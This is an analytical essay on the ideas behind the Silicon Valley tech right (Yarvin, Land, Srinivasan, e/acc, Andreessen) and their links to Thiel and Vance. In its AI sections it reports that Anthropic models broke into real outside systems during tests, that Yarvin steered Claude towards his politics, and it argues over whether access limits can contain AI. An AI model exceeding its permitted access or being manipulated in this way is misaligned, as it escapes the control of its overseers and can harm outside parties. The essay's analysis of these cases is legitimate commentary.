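# The Ideas Behind the Tech Right: Yarvin, Land, Srinivasan and Effective Accelerationism

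## Who are the tech right, and what did Yarvin and Land argue?

The tech right are Silicon Valley founders and investors who allied with Donald Trump and want companies to build artificial intelligence fast, under light regulation. The investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen are among its best-known members, and Vice President JD Vance worked in venture capital before he entered politics. The group is a minority in its own industry. In *What Ever Happened To Neoreaction?* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander put the ratio of Democrats to Republicans among tech employees at ten to one. People who look for the ideas behind the group usually name four currents: Curtis Yarvin's neoreaction, Nick Land's accelerationism, Balaji Srinivasan's network state, and effective accelerationism, or e/acc.

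The main texts span about thirty years. Land, a British philosopher then at the University of Warwick, wrote his first essays on capitalism and machines in the 1990s. Yarvin, a programmer in San Francisco, started the blog *Unqualified Reservations* in 2007 under the pseudonym Mencius Moldbug. According to the blog's archive, he is widely credited with founding neoreaction, an anti-democratic school of thought. Land gave the school its other name in 2012 with a long online essay, *The Dark Enlightenment*. Srinivasan, an entrepreneur, gave a talk in 2013 about leaving the American system and published a book on the network state in 2022. E/acc began online that same year, and Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" followed in 2023.

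### Why Yarvin gave up on democracy

Yarvin argues that universities and the press govern, while elected politicians mostly do not. In a 2008 essay, reprinted in Cave Complex's *Patchwork, A Reader*, he describes government agencies as working "under the close supervision of the universities and the press". He calls this unelected power the Cathedral and says it has no central direction. In "A Brief Explanation of the Cathedral" (2021), he explains its unity by a kind of natural selection. Professors and journalists compete for attention, and ideas that give experts more to do win out, so thousands of people arrive at the same opinions without conspiring. Yarvin also traces the history of those opinions. In passages that Land quotes, he calls modern progressivism a "nontheistic Christian sect" descended from the English Dissenters through the New England Puritans.

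This is plausible as a description of a bias, since most people like ideas that make them important, but it is much weaker as an account of who rules. Scholars and reporters may also agree because they have looked at the same evidence, and Yarvin offers no test to distinguish that from agreement caused by the bias he describes. Policy also sometimes moves right, and Alexander points out that conservative victories have cast doubt on the neoreactionary belief that democracy must drift left forever.

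In *Against political freedom* (2007), Yarvin argues that reformers can't fix government by winning elections, because of how parties work. A party, he says, is a large group of people allied to seize power, and a party with scruples loses to one without them. Once a single party controls the state, it can hand the state's revenue to its supporters, creating a gangster state. Countries with two or more parties do better only because each party stops the others from looting openly, and even there, he thinks, journalists and civil servants become something like a party of their own. A reformer who wants to shrink the state must therefore build another party, with the same incentives as the rest. Land adds an economic argument from the libertarian Hans-Hermann Hoppe: a king has reason to preserve his country's value because he owns it, whereas an elected politician has the use of it for only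 a few years and so has reason to strip it.

Yarvin uses history carelessly to support this argument. He finds it hard to imagine the First World War happening if the Hohenzollerns, Habsburgs and Romanovs still ruled, but all three dynasties did rule in 1914, and their governments took their empires to war. Elsewhere in the post he says Prussia had degenerated into "quasi-democratic nationalist militarism", so he might reply that nationalism and mass politics had already corrupted these monarchies. But if any monarchy that starts a great war counts as half a democracy, no war could be evidence against monarchy.

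### A state with shareholders

As a replacement, Yarvin proposes neocameralism, which he named after cameralism, the administrative doctrine of Frederick the Great's Prussia. "A state is a business which owns a country", he writes, and its residents are its customers. Investors hold tradable shares, each with one vote and a claim on the profit. They elect a board, which hires and fires the managers. Residents keep what he calls personal freedom, such as the freedom to trade, choose a doctor or say what they like. They lose political freedom, which he defines as the freedom to do things solely to change what the government does. He considers that no great loss because he sees using politics for one's own benefit as extortion. His closest existing examples are Singapore and Dubai, though he grants that they are "not neocameralist paradises".

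In 2008 Yarvin extended the design to the whole world in a series of posts, compiled as Moldbug's *Patchwork* (2008). He proposed replacing existing states with tens or hundreds of thousands of tiny sovereign ones. He calls each piece of territory a patch and the company that owns it a realm. Residents who dislike their realm should move, so the design is "all 'exit,' no 'voice.'" The terms come from the economist Albert Hirschman, who in 1970 distinguished leaving a failing organisation (exit) from staying to complain (voice). Yarvin supports small states by arguing that ancient Greece, medieval Italy and Europe before 1914 flourished while politically divided, but their states also fought one another constantly. He admits that fourteenth-century Italy was "anything but stable", and lists ways in which a patchwork could fail, including one realm dominating the others and a war between two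 blocs.

Suppose a city run on Yarvin's model has land and buildings worth $200 billion. He suggests a property tax on values that the owners declare themselves. Each owner posts a price, pays tax on it and must sell to anyone who offers that much, which discourages owners from declaring too high or too low a value. A 2 per cent tax would bring in $4 billion a year. If police, roads and everything else cost $2.5 billion, the profit is $1.5 billion, or $1,500 for each of a million shares. The shareholders may live anywhere. Their board appoints a chief executive, who runs the city without a legislature.

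If the chief executive started robbing shopkeepers, the board could vote to dismiss him. In an ordinary company a court would enforce that vote, but here no court stands above the company, and the chief executive commands the police. Yarvin's solution is cryptographic. Every government weapon, down to small arms, would need an authorisation code to fire, so that only loyal units had working guns. The directors would hold a key that overrides the chief executive's, and might live abroad or vote in secret so that he could not torture it out of them. Alexander, who had complained in 2023 that Yarvin never said what would happen if the rulers were evil, sets out this answer at length in *Moldbug Sold Out* (2025).

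Alexander does not think the comparison with companies holds. A company can manage without separated powers because a state already enforces its bylaws, but a state has to create that enforcement itself. Yarvin's early writings at least address this difficulty, but his system then depends on the locks and on whoever writes and repairs their software. *checked power* (2016), by a sympathetic blogger, agrees that shareholder control "absolutely requires" the locked weapons, but doubts that they are practical and falls back on the state as a family business. Yarvin had invented neocameralism to avoid that model, which he wrote was suited to a corner shop but not to a continent, which needs professionals.

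A robbed shopkeeper has less power than the board. He can complain, if the company provides a comment box, or he can leave. Yarvin relies on the threat of people leaving, because a state that breaks its promises frightens people, which lowers property prices and hurts the shareholders. In the invented city, a 5 per cent fall in prices would cut tax revenue by $200 million and the dividend from $1,500 to $1,300, enough for the board to notice. This protects people whose departure would lower property prices, but the company can profit from driving out others. If clearing out a poor district raised the total value of property by 1 per cent, the company would earn another $40 million a year.

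People who cannot afford to leave are the hardest case. Other realms, run for profit, would have little reason to admit someone old, ill or penniless. Patri Friedman, a libertarian whom Land quotes with approval, calls free exit the only universal human right, but sovereign companies would have no authority above them to enforce it.

*Shall we get ahead of the cycle with the next JD Vance* (2024), a post on Freethought Blogs, quotes what Yarvin wrote in 2008 about residents who are "not productive". He proposes turning them into biodiesel for the city's buses, says he is joking, and then says in earnest that the goal is "a humane alternative to genocide". The best one he can think of is to "virtualize" these people, which means permanent solitary confinement with a virtual-reality interface to keep them sane. The editor of the archive of Yarvin's blog warns readers not to take everything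 he writes as Moldbug literally, and this passage may be an example. Whether or not he means the proposal literally, Yarvin concedes that a state run for profit has no financial reason to keep such people, and he leaves what happens to them to the owners.

Alexander's larger complaint is that Yarvin has since abandoned his own safeguards. In his early posts, Yarvin told followers to avoid all political activism, including lawsuits and campaign contributions, because he thought right-wing populism led to Hitler. In 2025, he wanted Trump to have a chief executive's powers, with no board that could dismiss him. Alexander collected sixteen conditions that Yarvin had set in the old posts for a safe transition and found that the Trump administration met none of them.

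Yarvin and Land also believe that racial groups differ in inherited intelligence, and that polite society treats the opposite view as religious dogma. Land rejects white nationalism as self-defeating, but he writes at great length about the supposed hereditary traits of whole populations. In a passage that Land reproduces, Yarvin asks what evidence shows that all people are "born with identical potential for neurological development". But the case for equal political rights has never depended on identical brains, and no study has shown that genes explain the average differences in test scores between racial groups.

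### Land's runaway process

Land came to neoreaction late and by a different route. In the 1990s, influenced by the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, he described capitalism as a self-reinforcing loop: markets pay for better machines, better machines enlarge the markets, and humans serve the process without controlling it. "Machinic Desire" (1993) depicts the history of capitalism as an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence that assembles itself from the resources of its enemy, humanity. Land sides with the invader. This is the original right-wing form of accelerationism, the view that people should speed up the joint growth of capital and technology instead of restraining it.

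Much of *The Dark Enlightenment* restates Yarvin, but Land fits the material into his own theory of modernity, which he defines as economic growth that outruns population growth. He argues that science and commerce drive this growth and that politics holds it back, because democratic majorities learn to vote themselves the proceeds. Growth that should have kept accelerating then levels off. His remedy is to make people face the consequences of their actions more directly. His example of the opposite is Greece inside the euro, where, as he puts it, you decide what you do and then vote on the consequences.

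He sees three possible futures: a new wave of modernity centred on China, a new dark age, or a Western revival after a collapse. He thinks the first is by far the most plausible, and dismisses India as too far gone in democratic decay to compete seriously. But India's economy has grown faster than China's every year since 2021, which fits poorly with the theory that democracy consumes growth.

Yarvin and Land want different things from the same small states. Yarvin describes the Manhattan he would like to live in, with safe streets, cheap wine and unregulated restaurants, under an owner whose authority nobody can challenge. Land wants to remove restraints on technology. *The Dark Enlightenment* ends at what he calls the "bionic horizon", the point past which nobody can tell a population, including its ruler, apart from its technology. A sovereign as secure as Yarvin's could also forbid the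 technology. Alexander thinks that neoreaction and Land's accelerationism "weren't naturally compatible" and mixed for social reasons, and he recalls that Land was openly excited by the prospect of robots killing all humans.

Land's disagreement with AI safety researchers follows from this. Many of them accept the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so that a machine far cleverer than people might care only about making paperclips. In "Against Orthogonality", a 2013 blog post, Land agrees with them that a capable agent, whatever its goal, will also want to survive, gather resources and become more intelligent, because these help with almost any goal. But he concludes that those drives are the only real ones. A mind able to rebuild itself, he argues, would abandon paperclips and pursue more intelligence for its own sake. On this view, there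 is nothing to fear from a machine with a stupid goal, and trying to give machines human values means trying to restrain them.

Land's conclusion does not follow. An agent that seeks intelligence in order to make paperclips still wants paperclips, and it has every reason to protect that goal as it improves itself. Evolution may well have turned means into ends in animals, as Land says, but the orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible. To refute it, he would have to show that an intelligent mind with a fixed goal is impossible. Even if he were right, this would reassure only people who share his preferences, because a machine that valued nothing but its own intelligence would have no use for human beings either.

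### Yarvin's case that there is no AI risk

Yarvin dismisses the danger for nearly the opposite reason. He expects the machines to stay weak and obedient, and argues this in two posts on his newsletter, Gray Mirror. Neither is dated, but a reader's comment under the first about Elon Musk buying Twitter suggests 2022. That post, *Do not punch rationalists*, responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer best known for arguing that a superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. Yarvin disagrees because he thinks that intelligence has diminishing returns and that AIs are "natural slaves", since their owners decide what they may do. He would let an AI make GET requests, which fetch web pages, but not the POST and PUT requests that place an order or change a record.

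Readers sent Yarvin cases where GET requests alone had done damage. In *The diminishing returns of intelligence* he concedes the detail ("you are right and I was wrong") but defends the principle. He thinks the smartest people alive are already close to the point where more intelligence adds little. A machine trying to manipulate a system administrator can send only messages the administrator would find normal, which limits how much its intelligence can help. He also argues that intelligence can't make up for missing information, and borrows the physicist Richard Feynman's puzzle about the length of the Emperor of China's nose. If nobody has seen the nose, a genius with portraits and DNA will still do worse than the emperor's doctor with a pair of calipers. Yarvin thinks finding software flaws poses the same problem. Some servers would surely fall to the right request, but "infinite intelligence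 won't be infinitely better at finding them".

The point about ignorance has some force against Yudkowsky's scenario, in which an AI designs working nanotechnology by thought and orders the parts by email. Yarvin replies that nobody can simulate matter well enough to skip the experiments. The point has much less force against hacking, because an attacker can find a flaw by reading the program's code and can test a guess in seconds. Yarvin had made fun of the idea that an AI could get anywhere by planting a line in a server's log. One of his readers brought up log4shell, a flaw that sat for years in an open-source component on millions of machines. It let an attacker plant a line that made the logging software itself run the attacker's code, without having to persuade an administrator.

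Another essay in which Yarvin made the same case drew a discussion on LessWrong, the forum that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing. The thread, *What's the LW take on Curtis Yarvin's article about AI safety?*, quotes his example in which a cat has an IQ of 14, you have 140, and a superintelligence has 14,000, but the superintelligence understands addition hardly better than you do. The person who opened the thread answered that machines would escape the limits of human speed and energy, and that human control over them might hold early on but would weaken as they became part of the economy. Another commenter pointed to protein folding, where an AI system had succeeded after people had tried hard and failed, and thought the real disagreement was whether superintelligence can exist at all. The replies are short and partly rude (one calls Yarvin a fool), but they find the weak spot in his argument.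 Addition leaves little room for improvement, and the same three minds would differ much more at chess.

Yarvin still writes about AI, and in "Redpilling Claude" (January 2026) he described steering the AI company Anthropic's chatbot towards his own politics. His claims about hacking have held up only in part. Epoch AI (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, reviewed the public evidence on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Yarvin had been talking about finding flaws, so the evidence weakens that part of his argument without refuting it. His argument from slavery has held up less well. He asked who would ever let a black box act on the outside world, and companies now sell AI agents for that purpose. It has also happened by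 accident. Anthropic (2026), in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, described four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during tests, after a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

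## What do the network state and effective accelerationism propose?

Balaji Srinivasan shares Yarvin's preference for exit over voice, but he starts with the people who leave and leaves territory for later. In a 2013 talk, *Silicon Valley's Ultimate Exit*, he argued that the founders of Google could not have reformed Microsoft by joining it as employees 26,000 and 26,001. They started their own company instead, and once such a company succeeds, the old one imitates it. He thinks countries work the same way. His father grew up on a dirt floor in India and emigrated because he could not have fixed the economy within his lifetime by voting. Srinivasan compared the United States to Microsoft and proposed an "opt-in society, ultimately outside the US, run by technology".

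Srinivasan calls the establishment the Paper Belt, by which he means Boston for its universities, New York for publishing and finance, Los Angeles for film and Washington for law. This overlaps with Yarvin's Cathedral, but his quarrel with it is commercial. Software companies were taking these cities' business, and Srinivasan expected the cities to blame Silicon Valley for unemployment. He advised his audience not to fight ("they have aircraft carriers; we don't"). People could leave gradually, and he counted reading Reddit instead of watching television as a small exit.

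### From an online group to a country

Srinivasan turned the talk into a programme in his book *The Network State* (2022). Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, quotes the book's shortest definition in his review, *What do I think about network states?* (2022). It describes a network state as a closely aligned online community that can act together, crowdfunds land around the world and eventually gains diplomatic recognition from existing states. A longer definition adds a recognised founder, a cryptocurrency and a "moral innovation", meaning something the members think is good and the rest of the world thinks is bad, or the reverse.

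One of Srinivasan's examples is a society that rejects sugar. Under his seven steps, a founder would first gather followers online and then organise them to act as a group, perhaps by buying glucose monitors in bulk. Next they would meet in person and start trading in their own currency. In the fourth step they would pool money for an apartment building and ban sugar inside it, and in the fifth they would link it with similar buildings in other countries. They would then publish a census of their people, income and property on a blockchain, so that outsiders could check it. Finally, they would ask a government for recognition. The sugar-free society could skip this last step, but a society that wanted to ignore American drug regulation would need recognition unless it found a friendly state governor.

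The moral innovation separates Srinivasan from Yarvin, who thinks of residents as customers. Srinivasan cites the historian Paul Johnson's observation that America's religious colonies survived better than its commercial ones, and concludes that a new society needs a cause. He also wants members to consent by signing a "social smart contract" before they enter. The chapter *On Network States* describes this as a program on a blockchain that gives an administrator limited powers over each member's digital accounts. If members misbehave, the society can hold an online trial, freeze their deposits and lock its doors to them. A startup society governs only people who have joined, unlike a realm in Yarvin's patchwork, which governs whoever lives on its land.

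The founder still keeps a great deal of power, because Srinivasan thinks a leader needs it to make hard and unpopular decisions. Members are protected mainly by their right to leave. He compares this with the carmaker Ford, and says its internal rules are ethical as long as the staff agreed to them and can resign. He grants that the argument is weaker for a company like Google, which people can hardly avoid. It should be weaker for a country too, since children born there would not have agreed to its rules. A member who owns a flat there, has children at the local school and keeps savings in the founder's currency would also find leaving much harder than changing jobs.

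While the society is small, the host country's police deal with violent criminals, and its courts have authority over the founder. This outside authority is an advantage over Yarvin's design, which has none. But full recognition would remove it. The society could then do its own policing, and Srinivasan expects robots directed "from a command line" to gradually take over police work. Whoever controlled that command line would be in much the same position as Yarvin's chief executive with the weapon codes.

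In the talk and in this chapter, Srinivasan treats intelligent machines mostly as equipment for new societies. In 2013 he looked forward to automated management and to humanoid robots that would let a person be anywhere in the world without flying. He told his audience to reject the prediction that machines would cause mass unemployment, which he saw as a way of blaming Silicon Valley for the government's failures. He answered that technology lowers prices and that goods only the rich can afford at first soon reach everyone else, an argument that addresses inequality better than it addresses who controls the robots.

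Boing Boing's *silicon valley investor called for far right mob to harass vulnerable journalists* (2021) quotes a New York Times report on emails between Srinivasan and Yarvin in 2013, after the news site TechCrunch had written about neoreaction's links to Silicon Valley. If things got hot, Srinivasan wrote, it might be interesting to "sic the Dark Enlightenment audience on a single vulnerable hostile reporter". His idea was to expose the reporter's private details and send damaging stories to the reporter's advertisers and friends. The emails show that Srinivasan considered using Yarvin's readers against a reporter, but they don't show that he got the network state from the patchwork. In the talk he takes exit and voice from Hirschman, and Buterin notes that the book repeatedly praises *The Sovereign Individual*, a 1997 book about how digital technology would free individuals from states.

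### Two reviews and a closed school

Buterin would happily live in a community built around healthy eating, but he is more excited by the chance to test rules that no existing country allows, such as compulsory liability insurance in place of licences. He thinks regulators care too much about the 20 people who die in a failed medical experiment and too little about the 200,000 who die because a treatment never got approved, and that a zone for volunteers could correct this imbalance.

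Buterin doubts that everyone can leave. Dozens of countries offer visas to digital nomads, he observes, but most of the Rohingya, a persecuted minority in Myanmar, have nowhere to go. He also warns that free societies whose citizens always leave may fall to neighbours whose citizens stay and fight. He has doubts about founders staying in charge, and wants each of them to commit in advance to handing power to the members. He worries too about harm that crosses borders. It would be hard to stop a hundred lightly regulated enclaves from developing something dangerous, such as superintelligent AI, against which he thinks local defences would be useless. He therefore does not want the enclaves to have absolute sovereignty.

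Dave Karpf, who teaches media and politics at George Washington University, is much ruder in *The Tech Barons have a blueprint drawn in crayon*. He complains that Srinivasan has no interest in what states do. He asks who would pay for the fire service and the electric grid if a flat joined a network state, who would clean the houses, and whether the cleaners would have rights. In the early stages, the host country would presumably provide all this. But members would then depend on public services while working towards independence from the government that pays for them, and Karpf suspects that wealthy people would use the scheme to avoid tax. He is less convincing when he calls the book a blueprint for what Elon Musk's cost-cutting team did in Washington, because the book is a plan for leaving a government and Musk's team took charge of one.

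Srinivasan has tried out the early steps. According to *Booted from Malaysia, tech guru Balaji Srinivasan finds a new patron* (Ang, 2026), he opened the Network School in 2024 as a 90-day pilot for about 100 people and extended it to a year-long programme in early 2025. It occupied part of Forest City, a largely unfinished development in the Malaysian state of Johor, across the water from Singapore. Participants paid $1,500 a month, or $18,000 a year, for a room, meals, a gym and technology workshops. They considered this cheap compared with similar programmes in Silicon Valley, but it is far more than the people Buterin worries about could afford. In *Popups are the new startups* (2025), Srinivasan wrote that turning an internet community into a physical one was now "politically, financially, and technically feasible".

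Network School's first failure was political. In July 2026, social media users alleged that Israelis had joined the school by entering Malaysia, which does not recognise Israel, on second passports. Immigration officers inspected the school and found everyone's documents valid. On 21 July the city council revoked its business licence anyway, saying it had broken the licence conditions and the rules for using the premises. *Malaysia revokes licence of Network School in Forest City* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, adds that some users had called Srinivasan's book itself a threat to Malaysian sovereignty. Johor's chief minister said that no company "may be placed above the sovereignty of the country's laws".

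CTech's *Balaji Srinivasan wanted a network state. He found the limits of sovereignty* (2026) concludes that such communities still depend on the governments whose land they occupy. That is right, and the seven steps make this dependence dangerous, because a society has to buy or rent property in someone else's country long before anyone recognises it. Buterin had suggested giving, say, a fifth of the votes in a network state to randomly chosen residents of the host city or country. His proposal at least addresses the community's relationship with its host, though it is unclear whether it would have calmed the dispute in Johor.

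What happened next gave Srinivasan's theory some support. The day after the closure, he signed a memorandum with Kazakhstan that he said would bring a new campus and faster visas. Governments do compete for communities like his, so a founder who loses one host may quickly find another. But the new host can also change its mind, and moving to Kazakhstan is harder for a resident than for the founder. During the same dispute, Malaysia ordered a dual American and Israeli citizen to leave, and the US State Department summoned Malaysia's ambassador to explain.

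### The physics of e/acc

Effective accelerationism takes its name from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good they can and often worry about AI. The best-known statement of effective accelerationism, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), appeared on the Substack of "Beff Jezos", the pseudonym of the physicist Guillaume Verdon. One footnote describes a hoped-for archipelago of network states competing for members and capital, and another attributes to Nick Land the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence.

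The argument starts from what the physicist Jeremy England calls dissipative adaptation, in which matter that takes in energy from its surroundings can rearrange itself to take in more. The *Notes* infer from this that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy available to do work) and turns it into entropy. On this view, life spreads because more organisms use up energy faster. Intelligence finds new sources of energy, companies and states are larger organisms that do the same, and capitalism directs resources to those that do this best. The *Notes* conclude that people should speed up the process and follow the "will of the universe".

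England's mathematics supports much less than this. In "Statistical Physics of Self-Replication" (2013), he worked out the least entropy that anything must produce when it copies itself:

entropy produced per copy ≥ ln(growth rate ÷ decay rate)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and entropy is measured in units of Boltzmann's constant. The growth rate is how often the thing makes a copy, and the decay rate is how often a copy falls apart into its raw materials. At the scale of molecules any process can run backwards, but the more entropy it produces, the less likely the reverse becomes. If something copies itself a million times as often as its copies fall apart, making each copy must produce at least ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8, units of entropy. For a ratio of two million, the minimum rises only to 14.5.

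This is only a minimum, so a replicator that produces 14 units per copy and one that produces 14,000 could both satisfy the inequality. When energy is scarce, the one that uses less will leave more descendants. England estimated that the bacterium *E. coli* gives off less than six times the minimum heat for its rate of growth, which makes it fairly efficient. Dissipative adaptation is a broader hypothesis than this inequality, but it concerns particular materials under particular sources of energy, and it doesn't show that some futures of the universe are better than others. A forest fire, for example, releases a forest's energy far faster than the living trees do, but that doesn't make the fire an improvement.

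Even if the universe did favour maximum consumption of energy, it wouldn't follow that anyone should help. If the outcome is certain, it needs no movement, and if people can prevent it, they have to decide whether they want it, and they can't decide that from physics. A reader commenting on the *Notes* made this point by imagining a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the will of the universe is to recycle her nutrients.

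The physics also gives human beings no special status. A civilisation of machines that used more energy than ours would do better by the standard in the *Notes*, whether or not any people survived. The *Notes* state that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and Verdon calls himself a post-humanist who expects consciousness to move into machines so that it can reach the stars. He tells readers not to fear intelligent machines without consciousness, because conscious ones would outcompete them. He gives no evidence for that, and an unconscious machine that was better at gathering resources would be a counterexample. Land similarly trusted that machines would come to value intelligence for its own sake.

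E/acc has a better argument against regulation, which does not depend on thermodynamics. Regulators know only part of what happens in an economy and use simple models to predict the rest, so they often get the consequences wrong. Many firms trying different things will find uses for a new technology that no official would have thought of. The *Notes* support this with a theorem of the biologist Ronald Fisher, according to which a population's average fitness rises faster when its members differ more in fitness.

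Fisher's theorem, however, describes populations in which the failures die and the successes reproduce. That process works for restaurants and most software, because a bad product ruins one company and the others learn from it. It would not work if a single failure could kill everyone, because no one would be left to learn. The argument also applies to laws. Fifty American states with different AI laws would provide plenty of variety, which anyone who values experiment for its own sake ought to welcome.

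### Andreessen's manifesto

Marc Andreessen gave these ideas their largest audience in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He credits Land by name with the "techno-capital machine", the combination of technology and markets that he calls an engine of endless growth, and he declares his belief in accelerationism. But he reverses what Land meant, writing, "The techno-capital machine works for us." A critic quoted on the blog Observational Epidemiology (2023) says this gets Land "exactly backwards", because in Land's view techno-capital controls humanity. Andreessen wants 50 billion people or more on Earth and expects humanity to remain in control of its tools.

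Andreessen's debt to e/acc is harder to measure. Like Verdon, he calls the market a form of intelligence, praises variance and wants to raise energy use to a thousand times today's level for everyone. But he does not use the thermodynamic argument, and he explains the failure of central planning by citing the economist Friedrich Hayek, who made the point long before e/acc existed. Citing Hayek is also awkward for the manifesto, which Farrell (2023), in *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet*, reads as a creed that repeats "we believe" 113 times. Farrell points out that Hayek fiercely attacked what he called the religion of the engineers.

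Andreessen argues that AI could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and friendly fire, so any slowing of AI "will cost lives", and he calls preventing the AI that would have saved them "a form of murder". He is right that delay has victims, and nuclear power is a serious precedent, because fear held it back while people went on breathing coal smoke. But he counts only the deaths that delay would cause, and leaves out those that AI might cause. Suppose AI would save a million lives a year, so that a year's delay would lead to a million deaths. If AI might also kill all eight billion people, a delay that lowered the probability of this by 1 in 8,000 would save as many lives, on average, as were lost by waiting. Someone who thinks the risk is far smaller than 1 in 8,000 should agree with Andreessen, and someone who thinks it is several per cent should not. The manifesto gives no estimate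 of the risk, and lists "existential risk" among the slogans of a six-decade "demoralization campaign" against technology.

He is equally confident that comparative advantage guarantees high employment in a free market at any level of technology. The theory shows that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. It doesn't show that the weaker party will earn enough to live on, and people fear they won't when a machine can do their job for less.

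Andreessen's manifesto ends with a list of 56 "patron saints" in place of footnotes. Beff Jezos and another e/acc writer, bayeslord, come first, and Land is also listed, so Andreessen himself credits both e/acc and Land as sources. Most of the others are economists, inventors and defenders of free markets. The more unexpected names include the socialist Bertrand Russell, the fictional character John Galt, and Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, the Italian Futurist who became a Fascist and whose own manifesto Andreessen paraphrases.

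Andreessen's list omits Yarvin, Srinivasan and Thiel. The omissions prove little by themselves, since Srinivasan had been a partner at Andreessen's firm, and Reason's *Balaji Srinivasan* reports that Andreessen credits him with "the highest output per minute" of good new ideas. The text is better evidence. Andreessen attacks unelected experts in terms that Yarvin's readers would recognise, but anyone who had read Hayek or Thomas Sowell, both on the list, could have written the same. Andreessen also names authoritarianism as an enemy and wants liberal democracies to be strong, and Yarvin would reject both positions.

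## How much did Yarvin influence Thiel and Vance?

Evidence of intellectual influence comes in roughly four grades. The strongest is open acknowledgement, such as Andreessen's list of patron saints, though politicians also name writers to please an audience. Money and personal ties are weaker evidence, because they show that someone had the chance to pick up an idea but not that he did. Shared vocabulary is weaker still, since a phrase like "red pill" soon reaches people who couldn't name the writer who popularised it. The weakest is a resemblance between a proposal and a later policy, because two people who dislike the same civil service can think of the same remedy independently.

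### Thiel's doubts about democracy

People who argue that Yarvin influenced Thiel usually start with a sentence from *The Education of a Libertarian*, Thiel's 2009 essay for the online journal Cato Unbound: "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible." Yarvin had been blogging for two years by then. In a 2014 article, reprinted in China Heritage's *Contra Trump*, the journalist Corey Pein argued that Thiel was echoing Yarvin, but conceded that Thiel had never publicly endorsed the neoreactionary programme.

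In the essay Thiel tells a different story, in which his views changed over two decades. At Stanford in the late 1980s he started a student newspaper to fight campus orthodoxy, but later decided that he had mostly been writing for people who already agreed with him. As a young lawyer and trader in Manhattan in the 1990s, he concluded that capitalism "simply is not that popular with the crowd". The bailouts of the financial crisis ended what hope he had left. He also blamed the growth in welfare recipients and the extension of the vote to women, because he thought both groups were hard for libertarians to win over. He later added that nobody should lose the vote, though he had little hope that voting would improve anything. He never mentions Yarvin in the essay. The ally he names is Patri Friedman, who wanted to build settlements at sea.

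Thiel also proposed a different remedy from Yarvin's. He wanted "an escape from politics in all its forms" through the internet, outer space or the ocean, while Yarvin wanted to put existing territory under a better-designed ruler. Thiel's position in 2009 was closer to Srinivasan's. He also rejected the idea, close to Land's view, that technology has "a momentum or will of its own".

Thiel's doubts therefore probably came before any contact with Yarvin, but the evidence is mostly his own recollection. A New Yorker article on Max Chafkin's biography of Thiel confirms that Thiel co-founded the *Stanford Review* in 1987, when Yarvin was in his early teens. This shows that Thiel was a conservative early, but not that he already doubted democracy. He could also have been reading Yarvin's blog by 2009 and sharpened his wording because of it.

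Thiel's ties to Yarvin are better documented than Yarvin's influence on him. In *Curtis Yarvin helped inspire DOGE. Now he scorns it* (Washington Post, May 2025), Jamison and Dwoskin report Yarvin's account that Thiel's firm Founders Fund invested $250,000 in Tlon, the company behind Yarvin's computing platform. According to Pein, Thiel had also paid Tlon's co-founder, John Burnham, $100,000 to skip college in 2011, when Burnham planned to mine asteroids. These are small sums for Thiel, and Tlon had other backers with no obvious interest in monarchy, including an early investor, Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who also funds research into the dangers of AI. The investment shows that Thiel knew Yarvin and was willing to do business with him.

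Yarvin described his friendship with Thiel in private emails that BuzzFeed News published in 2017. Shortly after the 2016 election, he told Milo Yiannopoulos, an editor at the right-wing site Breitbart, that he had been "coaching Thiel". Yiannopoulos replied that Thiel certainly needed guidance on politics. "Less than you might think!" Yarvin answered. He had watched the election at Thiel's house, and he called Thiel "fully enlightened", adding that he "just plays it very carefully". Thiel declined to comment.

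The email suggests at least as readily that Thiel had already largely made up his mind as that Yarvin converted him, since Yarvin says Thiel needs little coaching. Writers often quote it as proof of conversion. Yarvin was also boasting to a well-connected acquaintance. In The Baffler's *The Moldbug Variations*, Pein calls the exchange a "smoking gun" that proves the two were ideological comrades, but even he doubts that Thiel relied on Yarvin for close tactical advice. Yarvin later gave "fully enlightened" a weaker meaning. "Fully enlightened for me means fully disenchanted," he told the New York Times in an interview that UnHerd quotes. He explained that people on the new right share an absence of belief more than any positive belief. By that definition, Thiel could be fully enlightened without sharing Yarvin's monarchism.

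Pein also points to a 2012 Stanford lecture in which Thiel said that a startup "is basically structured as a monarchy". This sounds like Yarvin, but Thiel was explaining why founders should control their companies. Pein admits that Thiel didn't extend the argument to countries, the step that makes Yarvin's theory distinctive.

The two most quoted judgements on Yarvin's relationship with Thiel are weaker evidence of Yarvin's influence than people tend to assume. Both appear in *Dark Enlightenment*, a wiki article on the movement. The historian Joshua Tait calls the relationship Yarvin's "most important connection", which describes its importance to Yarvin's career. Chafkin calls Yarvin the "house political philosopher" of Thiel's circle, which includes younger men such as Blake Masters, a Thiel employee who ran for the Senate in 2022. But someone in that role may only supply arguments for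 what Thiel already thinks. On this evidence, Yarvin gained more from the relationship than Thiel did.

Andreessen's ties to Yarvin look similar. Jamison and Dwoskin report that he has called Yarvin a friend and cited his ideas, and that his firm also invested in Tlon. He still defended liberal democracy in his manifesto.

### What Vance took from Yarvin

Vance, unlike Thiel, has credited Yarvin in public. In 2021, while running for the Senate in Ohio, he said on the podcast *Jack Murphy Live* that "this guy, Curtis Yarvin" had "written about some of these things", according to the transcript in WBUR's *JD Vance and the rise of the 'New Right'* (2024). Vance said he sympathized with people who wanted to eliminate the administrative state, but that another option was to "just seize the administrative state for our own purposes". He then advised Trump to "fire every single mid-level bureaucrat,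 every civil servant in the administrative state" and give their jobs to "our people". If the courts tried to stop him, Trump should answer as Andrew Jackson supposedly did: "The chief justice has made his ruling. Now let him enforce it."

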